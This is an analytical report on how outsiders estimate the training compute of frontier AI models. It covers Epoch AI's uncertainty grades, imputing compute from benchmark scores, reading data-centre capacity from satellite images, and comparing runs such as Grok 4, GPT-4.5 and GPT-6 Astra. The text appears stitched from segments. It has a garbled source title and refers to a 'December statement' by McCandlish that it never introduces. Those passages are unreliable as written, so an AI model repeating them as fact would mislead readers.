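An estimate can be graded Confident, meaning within a factor of three, even if the developer doesn't report utilisation. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is graded only Likely, meaning within a factor of ten. Its developers reported that they trained it on one V100 for a week, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's faster matrix circuits, and these details could change the estimate by a factor of four. Because there is no grade between Confident and Likely, the recorded interval can be much wider than the real uncertainty.

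Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP from second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The Speculative grade's factor of 31 in either direction gives a range from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26. The low end is hard to believe because it is below Epoch AI's figure for Llama 2 70B, a much weaker model. By August 2026, Epoch AI's capability table listed the same estimate as Likely, which fits the longer definitions of the grades better, since they give a detailed leak as a typical basis for Likely. If the leaked chip count and duration that Transformer cites are right, the remaining range is less than twofold, so most of the range under either grade comes from doubt about whether the leak is accurate.

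The grades are also easy to misread. Each one applies to the most uncertain of the values that the record contains for compute, parameters and dataset size. Epoch AI's table gives Claude Fable 5 the grade Confident but has no compute figure for it, so a reader who saw only the grade might think that its training compute was well established.

### Reading compute from test scores

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its hardware, outsiders often have only test scores to work from. Epoch AI used a method it calls imputation. It collected benchmark scores for models with known compute and fitted an S-shaped curve to show how scores on each benchmark rise with compute. For an undocumented model, it found the compute at which each curve reaches the model's score, then took the median across all available benchmarks as the estimate.

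In its simplest form, the curve is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where s is the share of questions answered correctly, x is the base-ten logarithm of compute, x₀ is the point at which models get half the questions right, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

x = x₀ + ln(s / (1 − s)) / k

Suppose that models score 50 percent at 10^25 FLOP and that k is 1.5. A score of 70 percent then implies 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP and a score of 72 percent implies 4.3 × 10^25, so two points raise the estimate by only 16 percent. Near the top of the curve, going from 95 to 97 percent more than doubles the estimate, from 9 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^27. A few badly worded questions could shift a score by two points, so a benchmark on which the best models score close to 100 percent is almost useless for estimating their compute.

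Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out a model with known compute, refitting the curves, and comparing the estimate with the true figure. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen-2 was 3.4 × 10^24 against a true 3.0 × 10^24, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 × 10^24 against a true 1.0 × 10^24. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, its estimates for the three models were off by factors of 2.1, 3.2 and 1.2. Across all seven comparisons, the average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

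This is better than one might expect from test scores alone, but Epoch AI still advises readers to treat the results as "fairly speculative". That caution seems right, because seven comparisons are few and the test covered only models whose training compute was known, while the method is meant for models whose developers keep their techniques secret. The largest error was an overestimate for DeepSeek-V2, a mixture-of-experts model from a developer known for training capable models with little compute. If a closed developer's methods make each operation four times as productive, the estimate of its compute will be about four times too high.

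The institute tried to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But an outsider can't tell which models are as efficient as a closed one without knowing the closed model's training compute, which is what the method is supposed to estimate. The choice of comparison models therefore depends on a guess at that figure. Epoch AI gave no imputed figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than the others, and progress in algorithms would have made its compute look too high. By contrast, the imputed estimate for GPT-4.5 is far below a newer one. It is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the institute's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, but 3.8 × 10^26 in a newer table from Epoch AI, nearly six times as much.

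Post-training weakens the link between scores and compute even further. DeepSeek released an updated V3 in March 2025. Epoch AI's table lists it at the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP as the original, but it scores four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The May 2025 version of R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base, scores nine points above the original V3 with about 20 percent more recorded compute. In the Llama 3.1 family, a nine-point gain corresponds to roughly nine times the compute. Someone who used the Llama curve to estimate R1's compute from its score would therefore mistake better post-training for a run several times larger.

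Epoch AI doesn't impute training compute from benchmark scores for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. These models generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so part of their score comes from compute used after training. Imputation can even rank models by training compute in the wrong order. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scores higher. Most of the leading models of 2026 also reason before they answer, so imputation isn't much help with the models that people most want to know about.

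Imputed figures can also distort research on how capability depends on compute. The imputed models lie close to the fitted curve by construction, since their compute estimates came from it. Including them would make the relationship look tighter than it is, and adding more of them would only make the researcher more confident. Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any such analysis and labels each record in its database with its estimation method so that they can. This helps people who use the database directly, but not readers who find a chart or a single number elsewhere without the label.

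Sometimes the evidence only supports a judgement about whether a run reached a threshold. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes took at least 10^25 FLOP, but gives no compute estimate for eight of them. It names another 22 that it thinks were below the threshold, though it can't rule out that they reached it. OpenAI's video model Sora is on the list of 33 because viewers preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI had enough chips for a larger run. Such a yes-or-no judgement can be reasonable when the evidence doesn't support a specific number, but it assumes that the better product needed more compute.

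### Which models have an estimate

According to Epoch AI, the database covers 3,731 models and has training compute figures for 1,429 of them (38 percent). It has parameter counts for 64 percent, chip counts for 23 percent and training times for 15 percent. These shares include models dating back to the 1950s, so they understate the gaps at the current frontier.

Epoch AI's August 2026 table has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 Beta or Meta's Muse Spark, which come from five of the leading American developers. It has figures for some closed models from 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, but Epoch labels all three estimates "Speculative".

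Outsiders do somewhat better with open models. The same table gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, released in January by the Chinese company Moonshot. Both estimates are rated Likely rather than Confident. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K2.6, also has open weights but has no estimate.

The missing entries are not a random sample. Among the models in these examples that have a compute figure, the largest run falls from about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to less than 10^25 in 2026. Nobody believes the largest runs shrank that much. The drop reflects which developers still publish enough for an estimate. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run.

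Epoch AI's charts include only models for which it has an estimate, and it writes that the public information from companies and other organisations limits what it can collect. Some developers give details so vague that they fit a wide range of values, such as "months" of training or "trillions" of data points. Epoch AI also projects how many models will pass a given threshold, and it warns that its counts are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or well documented.

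When a field is empty, the reader at least knows that the model exists. Rahman and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers may also train large models without announcing them, and said they had no idea how many such models there were. Outsiders cannot use these methods on unannounced models, because they need to know a model's size, hardware or scores to make an estimate.

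## What do data centres, chips and spending reveal about a single run?

A company can't easily hide a data centre, even if it doesn't announce the model it trains there. The largest sites use as much power as a city, and the companies behind them apply for permits, buy chips from listed suppliers and report to investors. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate how many chips a site or a company has and how fast the chips could run, but they can't see what the chips are computing.

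### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI keeps a database of AI data centres, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its staff find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They recognise them by the cooling units on or around the buildings, the rows of backup generators and the substation. Cooling is especially useful because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. The staff count the cooling units and their fans, then estimate the capacity of each unit with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products:

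IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw. The formula divides by an overhead factor because the cooling also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for Google's site in Omaha, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. But the method fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, though they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

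Permits for backup generators allow a second estimate of a site's power, because owners often install enough generators to run the whole site. This is less and less true of the largest AI sites. Epoch AI believes its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. It adjusted the cooling model to fit its reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger. Other researchers would struggle to repeat the work exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain the image analysis in detail, and that SemiAnalysis sells its own model instead of publishing it.

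Epoch AI then estimates the number of chips by dividing the site's power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier. It states the site's speed in H100 equivalents, each equal to the peak eight-bit speed of one H100, or 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

A wrong guess about a data centre's chips can distort an estimate of its computing capacity more than a wrong power figure can. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents but lowered its power estimate only from 199 to 197 MW (*AI data centers updates*). It had revised its assumptions about the chips, replacing most of the Huawei chips with a mix that included more than 80,000 Nvidia H20s.

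In early December 2026, the database covered about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in sites below 100 MW, which are hard to find. For the largest training runs, coverage of the biggest sites matters more than total coverage. *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis from earlier in the year, says Epoch looked for the biggest sites first and thinks few larger ones exist.

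*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) relies less on images and more on web searches, company announcements and existing lists. Its dataset covers about 500 systems that started operating between 2019 and early 2025. These make up an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, but include about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. The hardware cost estimates are rougher than Epoch AI's power estimates, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90 percent of them to be within a factor of three of the actual cost.

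Throughout the period, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the speed that the largest known training runs needed. Part of this gap may arise because the researchers counted each system's speed in its fastest number format, which doubles the figure for an H100 system if the run used BF16. Unannounced models may also explain some of it. Even so, anyone who assumes that the biggest system was used for months to train one model will probably overestimate the run's size several times over.

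### Chip sales and company accounts

Chipmakers' sales show how much hardware exists in total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide sales through 2025 at about 20 million H100 equivalents. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay was three months, or 12 million if it was six.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much of this hardware each of five leading developers uses. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the following figures for December 2025, and the *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the evidence behind them. The last column shows the top of each 90% interval divided by the bottom.

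| Developer | Median, million H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence | Top / bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own figure for power capacity | 1.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity | 2.0 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share | 2.7 |
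| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Chip counts in SpaceX's stock-market filing | 1.3 |

OpenAI reported having 1.9 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. Using Nvidia's sales mix, Epoch AI estimated that this corresponded to 1.74 million H100 equivalents. A check based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gave a similar estimate of 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the estimate from the bill was about a third higher than the one from power capacity. The evidence on Anthropic is less consistent. The OpenAI memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42 percent as large. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or it may have paid less for them.

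The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are the widest because each shares its parent company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. Google has disclosed that around half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but that doesn't separate DeepMind from the rest. Google Cloud rents chips to outside customers and also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. The other half serves both DeepMind and products such as advertising. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 20 to 60 percent of the Cloud half and 40 to 80 percent of the other half. With its central values of 35 and 57 percent, DeepMind's share of the total is:

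0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57 = 0.46

This gives DeepMind about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI says the shares involve "significant guesswork", and the available evidence does little to narrow them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports $16.76 billion of shared costs for 2025. Most of that is AI research, but the figure also includes philanthropy and legal costs and doesn't separate chips from salaries. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training alone takes about 40 percent of Google's compute. That is hard to reconcile with half going to Cloud, since it would leave only a tenth for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else. Better satellite images wouldn't help, because they can't show whether chips are training Gemini or ranking advertisements.

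### An upper limit for one site

The calculation below uses Epoch AI's figures to find how large a run the biggest known site could have completed. The resulting limits are not Epoch AI's own.

Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, is the largest known data centre by computing speed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put its IT power at 946 MW in August 2026. SpaceX's filing lists a first cluster of 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and a second of 110,000 GB300s, both from the Blackwell generation, and describes an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s. Epoch AI concluded that SpaceXAI had completed this expansion by mid-June, because the site had cooling for about 850 MW and generators for about 900 MW. That brings the total to 440,000 chips, with about 2.15 kW of IT power per chip. Cleanview, which also uses satellite images, estimates roughly 550,000 chips, a quarter more.

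By Epoch AI's count, each chip has a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP8 and half that in BF16. If the whole site trained one model in BF16 for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation, the total would be:

440,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

A 100-day training run using all of Colossus 2 would total about 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16 or 7.6 × 10^27 in FP8. With a tenth of the site, the totals would be 3.8 × 10^26 and 7.6 × 10^26, both below 10^27. Reaching 10^27 in 100 days would take about 26 percent of the site in BF16 or 13 percent in FP8. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software that SpaceX bought in 2026, and the available records don't show how they divide it.

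On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW. By the end of the month, Epoch AI listed it at 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100 equivalents. The larger capacity raises the 100-day limit to 5 × 10^27 FLOP in BF16 and 10^28 FLOP in FP8, but only for runs that finish in 2027. No run that had finished by early December could have used it for 100 days.

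The same calculation works for earlier dates. Epoch AI has tracked the largest known site since August 2024 and found that the record computing speed doubled about every seven months. The last two columns give the most computation each site could do in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

| From | Largest known site | H100 equivalents | BF16 (FLOP) | FP8 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
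| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 6.8 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^27 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 3.8 × 10^27 | 7.6 × 10^27 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |

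On these assumptions, no known site could have completed a 10^27 run in 100 days before 2025. Such a run became possible in FP8 in spring 2025 and in BF16 that autumn. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest runs now use eight-bit numbers, so it is safer to use the FP8 column when rejecting a claim. A run twice as long could reach twice the total.

### How little of the capacity goes to final runs

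Developers use most of their chips for work other than training the next model they will release. Many chips run existing models for customers, which is called inference. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. Most of the research and development half went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released.

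*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of research compute spending that went to final training runs at three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which 9.6 percent went to the final training runs of the models it released. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, reported their spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video model Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent.

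These are final runs' shares of spending. Their shares of operations are probably higher, because Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do, owing to failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs account for 10 percent of spending at 40 percent utilisation and everything else runs at 20 percent, the final runs perform 18 percent of the operations.

Applying these shares to a company's research compute budget gives an estimate of the total compute for a year's final runs, but doesn't show how the company divided it between models. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on research compute in 2025. If final runs again took 10 percent, they cost $800 million. At $1.50 an hour for each H100 equivalent, which is within the range that Epoch AI derives from prices for long contracts in 2025, that pays for 533 million hours. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips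 would perform 7.6 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16 or 1.5 × 10^27 in FP8. With a share anywhere from 5 to 20 percent, the range is 3.8 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

The method is also partly circular. Denain and Wu calculated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's final runs mainly from Epoch AI's estimates of the runs' training compute. If those estimates are wrong, so are the shares, and anyone who uses the shares to estimate another run repeats the error.

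A yearly average can also hide a short period of heavy use. If OpenAI spent half its compute on research and a tenth of that on final runs, those runs would use an average of 5 percent of its chips over the year. If the same work were done in a single 100-day run, it would use 18 percent of the chips during that time.

A training run may use far fewer chips than its developer has available. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips for training its leading models. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000. An outsider who assumed that the run used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips threefold.

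### What capacity can refute

The limits above apply to a single site, but a developer can spread a run over several. SemiAnalysis, quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, calls Google the master of multi-site training, and Pilz and colleagues expect more companies to adopt it as power becomes scarce. A single entry in Epoch AI's database can also contain several buildings up to about 10 km apart, which the owner may not have connected into one cluster. To reject a claim about a run that could have used several sites, an outsider has to count all the chips the developer could have used.

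OpenAI can't have trained a model with 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2025 unless Epoch AI's range for the company's chips is badly wrong. The top of that range is 2.19 million H100 equivalents. If OpenAI had all of them from the start, used none to serve customers, and ran them for 200 days in FP8 at 50 percent utilisation, the run would have reached about 3.7 × 10^28 FLOP, little more than a third of 10^29. To reach 10^29 in 100 days at 40 percent utilisation, OpenAI would have needed 14.6 million H100 equivalents, nearly all the AI chips running in the world.

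A company's claim about a training run may still be false even if it had enough chips. OpenAI said that it trained GPT-6 Astra on 100,000 Blackwell chips. From December 2025, its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had computing capacity equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 100,000 Blackwell chips. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, which OpenAI also uses, was larger. So OpenAI had access to enough capacity, but the records don't show where the run took place.

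Physical evidence helps even less with claims that a run was small, such as Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 15,000 H100 equivalents in FP8 or 29,000 in BF16. That is 1 to 2.5 percent of the chips Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025, before it rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. A run five times as large would have needed no more than an eighth of those chips. Anthropic could have done either run without building anything that would show up in satellite images.

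## Which training run is the largest so far, and how sure can anyone be?

Among the models on the market in early December 2026, GPT-6 Astra is the most likely candidate for the largest training run, at very roughly 10^27 FLOP, but the evidence is weak. OpenAI has said how many chips it used but not for how long, Anthropic's largest models may have taken as much compute, and outsiders have no usable figure for Google's recent Gemini models. No developer has published a total compute figure for any model in the table.

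| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Range (FLOP) | Level of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's newer table | 6.4 × 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^26 | Outside estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Chips, time and xAI's statements | 1.5 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^27 | Outside estimate |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's newer table | 1.6 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^28 | Outside estimate, graded Speculative |
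| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's chip supply and pretraining losses | Unknown | Outside inference |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 9 × 10^26 | OpenAI's chip count, a press figure for the duration | 5.8 × 10^26 to 1.3 × 10^27 | Outside estimate with one self-reported input |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | By late November 2026 | Unknown | – | Unknown | None |
| Claude Mythos and Fable | 2026 | 3 × 10^26 or 10^27 | Two outsiders' guesses | Unknown | Speculation |
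| Google's largest Gemini | Unknown | Unknown, above 10^25 | Test scores and Google's chips | Unknown | Outside judgement |

The ranges mean different things. For GPT-4.5, the range is the spread of the available estimates. For the two Grok models, it is the margin for Epoch AI's grade, assuming "high-precision" in its older list means within a factor of three. For Astra, it follows from assumptions about the length of the run and the utilisation.

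### Grok 4 or GPT-4.5 in 2025

Two well-informed groups gave different answers for 2025. Epoch AI put Grok 4 first, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The AI Futures Project, when grading its own forecasts, judged that no leading company had substantially exceeded GPT-4.5's training run.

Most of the disagreement comes from the figure for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's older list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 6.4 × 10^25, apparently imputed from test scores. OpenAI's "ten times GPT-4", taken literally, implies 2.1 × 10^26, since Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10^25. Epoch AI's newer table gives 3.8 × 10^26. On these figures, Grok 4 is 8 times, 2.4 times or 1.3 times as large as GPT-4.5. The AI Futures Project was plainly wrong if the ratio is 8, but "not substantially exceeded" is a fair description if it is 1.3, because that gap is much smaller than the error in either estimate.

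The imputed 6.4 × 10^25 is the hardest of the three to believe, because GPT-4.5 did badly for its size and imputation underestimates the compute behind a large model that disappoints. Transformer quotes Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model. The list also gives 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4.5 would have taken only 1.7 times as much compute as GPT-4o and three times as much as GPT-4. The list's note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as "next-generation" models of a similar scale, but its figure for Grok 3 is seven times its figure for GPT-4.5.

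The Grok figures don't fit together well either. The older list puts Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation in BF16, the 100,000 H100s that xAI had in late 2024 would have needed 135 days to do that much computation, which is possible but leaves little time before the February release. xAI's chart then showed Grok 4 with the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and about as much again for reinforcement learning. That would put Grok 4 at about 9.2 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly twice what Epoch AI lists for it.

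Epoch AI may have lowered its figure for Grok 3 after compiling the older list. Or the bars may have shown chip time instead of operations. Reinforcement learning usually performs fewer operations per chip-hour, because the chips spend so long generating attempts. If its utilisation was a quarter of that in pretraining, an equal bar would add only 1.15 × 10^26 operations, for a total of 5.8 × 10^26. That is close to Epoch AI's number, but xAI has never said what the bars measured.

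The counting rule can also change which model comes first. If Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning, its pretraining took 2.5 × 10^26, less than the newer figure for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 would then be the larger pretraining run, even though Grok 4 used more compute in total. Some people credited xAI with 10^27 FLOP in 2025, but Transformer calls that claim dubious and reports other estimates nearer 10^26. Grok 4 is the better answer for 2025 if reinforcement learning counts, but its lead is uncertain.

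### Why GPT-5 was probably smaller

In September 2025, Epoch AI (2025) announced an article on why OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and said that GPT-6 would probably reverse this. In Transformer's account of the argument, OpenAI was short of chips and time. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Using around half its chips for three months would have been, in You's words, "pretty irresponsible", because the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training models to reason gave similar improvements for far less compute. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer, and a smaller base model with more reinforcement learning was the quickest way to do it.

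This is a good argument that GPT-5 had less pretraining than GPT-4.5. Whether it had less training compute in total depends on the reinforcement learning. Suppose that GPT-5's pretraining took a fraction p of GPT-4.5's total compute. GPT-5 overtakes GPT-4.5 only if its reinforcement learning took more than

(1 − p) / p

times its own pretraining. If p is one half, the two stages only need to be equal, which is what xAI's chart appeared to show for Grok 4 that same summer. If GPT-5 grew out of GPT-4o, as the AI Futures Project guesses, and the figures of 3.8 × 10^25 for GPT-4o and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5 are right, then p is one tenth and the reinforcement learning would have to be nine times the pretraining. That seems unlikely for 2025. Epoch AI's conclusion is therefore fairly safe if the base model was small, and doubtful if it was half the size of GPT-4.5 or larger.

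The losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 offer some support. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91 and GPT-4.5 a loss of 0.876. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the newsletter thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 almost three years later. OpenAI's methods presumably hadn't got worse since GPT-4.5, so the simplest explanation for a later model's higher loss on the same test is that it had less pretraining compute. This comparison avoids the unknown constants that make it hard to convert a loss into FLOP. It can still mislead, because a developer may train a small model for much longer than is efficient so that it is cheap to run, and such a model can have a high loss despite using a lot of compute.

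### GPT-6 Astra and the missing duration

For Astra, OpenAI has given the chip count of 100,000. The calculation below again uses 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip in BF16 and 30 to 50 percent utilisation. The remaining input is the duration, which Infobae, an Argentine news site, gives as 90 to 120 days. The lowest and highest results are:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.3 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds = 5.8 × 10^26 FLOP

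100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.5 × 10.4 × 10^6 seconds = 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP

The 10^27 threshold lies inside this range. A 120-day run reaches it at 39 percent utilisation, which is an ordinary value, while a 90-day run needs 51 percent.

Infobae gives no source for the duration of three to four months. The same article estimates a cost of $500 million to $1 billion, assuming $2.50 to $3.50 an hour for each chip. At $2.50, 100,000 chips cost $540 million for 90 days, and at $3.50 they cost $1.01 billion for 120 days. Because the cost range is calculated from the duration, it can't confirm the duration. Three to four months is also a natural guess for a large run, and the figure may have started as one. At 40 percent utilisation, a 60-day run would use 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a 180-day run would use 1.6 × 10^27.

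Infobae places the run at OpenAI's Abilene site, where it would have taken up nearly the whole capacity.

Training in the FP8 number format could put the total above the 10^27 threshold, because FP8 doubles the chips' peak speed. At the same utilisation, the range becomes 1.2 × 10^27 to 2.6 × 10^27. But developers don't always get the full benefit of FP8. DeepSeek reached only about 17 percent of its chips' FP8 peak when it trained V3. At 17 percent, Astra's chips would have performed 6.6 × 10^26 to 8.8 × 10^26 operations, which is below the threshold. Someone who learned the format would therefore still need to know the utilisation to tell whether the run exceeded 10^27.

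It is also unclear which part of Astra's training used the 100,000 chips. In backslashN's LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov takes the published loss curves as a sign that both OpenAI and Anthropic continue pretraining from earlier models instead of starting again each time. If OpenAI did this with Astra, some of the computation came before the run that its president described, and the true total is higher. You's forecast that no new pretraining run would reach 10^27 FLOP before 2027 may have been wrong by a few months, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

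Even less is known about the models that followed. In early December, thezvi's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model, and OpenAI has given no chip count for it. Its low loss shows that something in OpenAI's pretraining changed in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Larger runs could explain part of the change and better methods the rest. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts it but notes that the test set is small.

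Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has spoken of 400,000 chips for OpenAI's next round of training. If the chips ran for the duration and at the utilisation assumed for Astra, they would perform 2.3 × 10^27 to 5.2 × 10^27 operations in BF16. Huang gave no start date, so this estimate belongs in a forecast and not in the table.

### Claude as a test of outsiders

The two guesses for Anthropic's largest models differ by a factor of three. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted in the online analysis *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, speculated from the company's overall compute supply that Anthropic trained Mythos with around 10^27 FLOP. The supply was large enough, because a 100-day run of that size would have taken between an eighth and a quarter of the chips that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. But the same chips could also have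 done a run half or twice that size.

The analysis adds that 10^27 is roughly what the long-term trend predicts. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023 does give 1.3 × 10^27 by March 2026. A trend gives a reasonable starting guess for a model nobody knows anything about, but it isn't evidence about that model. The analysis found no reliable estimates.

Nesov assumes that Fable 5.0's training run used 3 × 10^26 FLOP in BF16. He arrived at this figure after Anthropic had corrected outsiders about its smaller models. His earlier guess for the Opus 4 models, 3 × 10^26 FLOP in FP8, was three times the limit in McCandlish's December statement.

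His original reasoning needed no leaked chip count. The price of a model and the profit its developer probably makes on it limit how much computation each token can take, and therefore how many parameters can be active. Nesov settled on 650 billion active parameters. He assumed 120 training tokens for each of them, as the efficient ratio for a mixture-of-experts model of this kind. The usual formula of six operations per parameter and token then gives:

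6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

He assumed FP8 because he expected Anthropic to prepare for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which are 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, compared with only twice as fast for older chips. After the statement, he changed several assumptions at once. The last row of the table applies the same formula to his revised inputs.

| | Before the statement | After |
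|---|---|---|
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 0.6 to 0.7 | About 0.4 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Chips, in H100s | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

Lower utilisation means each token takes more chip time, so the same price and profit allow only a smaller model. Model size affects total compute twice, because the number of training tokens rises with the parameter count. Going from 650 to 450 billion parameters therefore halves the compute, and halving the tokens per parameter halves it again. The lower total is consistent with the chips, because half as many chips, each running at half the speed after the switch to BF16, perform a quarter of the operations. The switch doesn't change the number of operations a given model needs.

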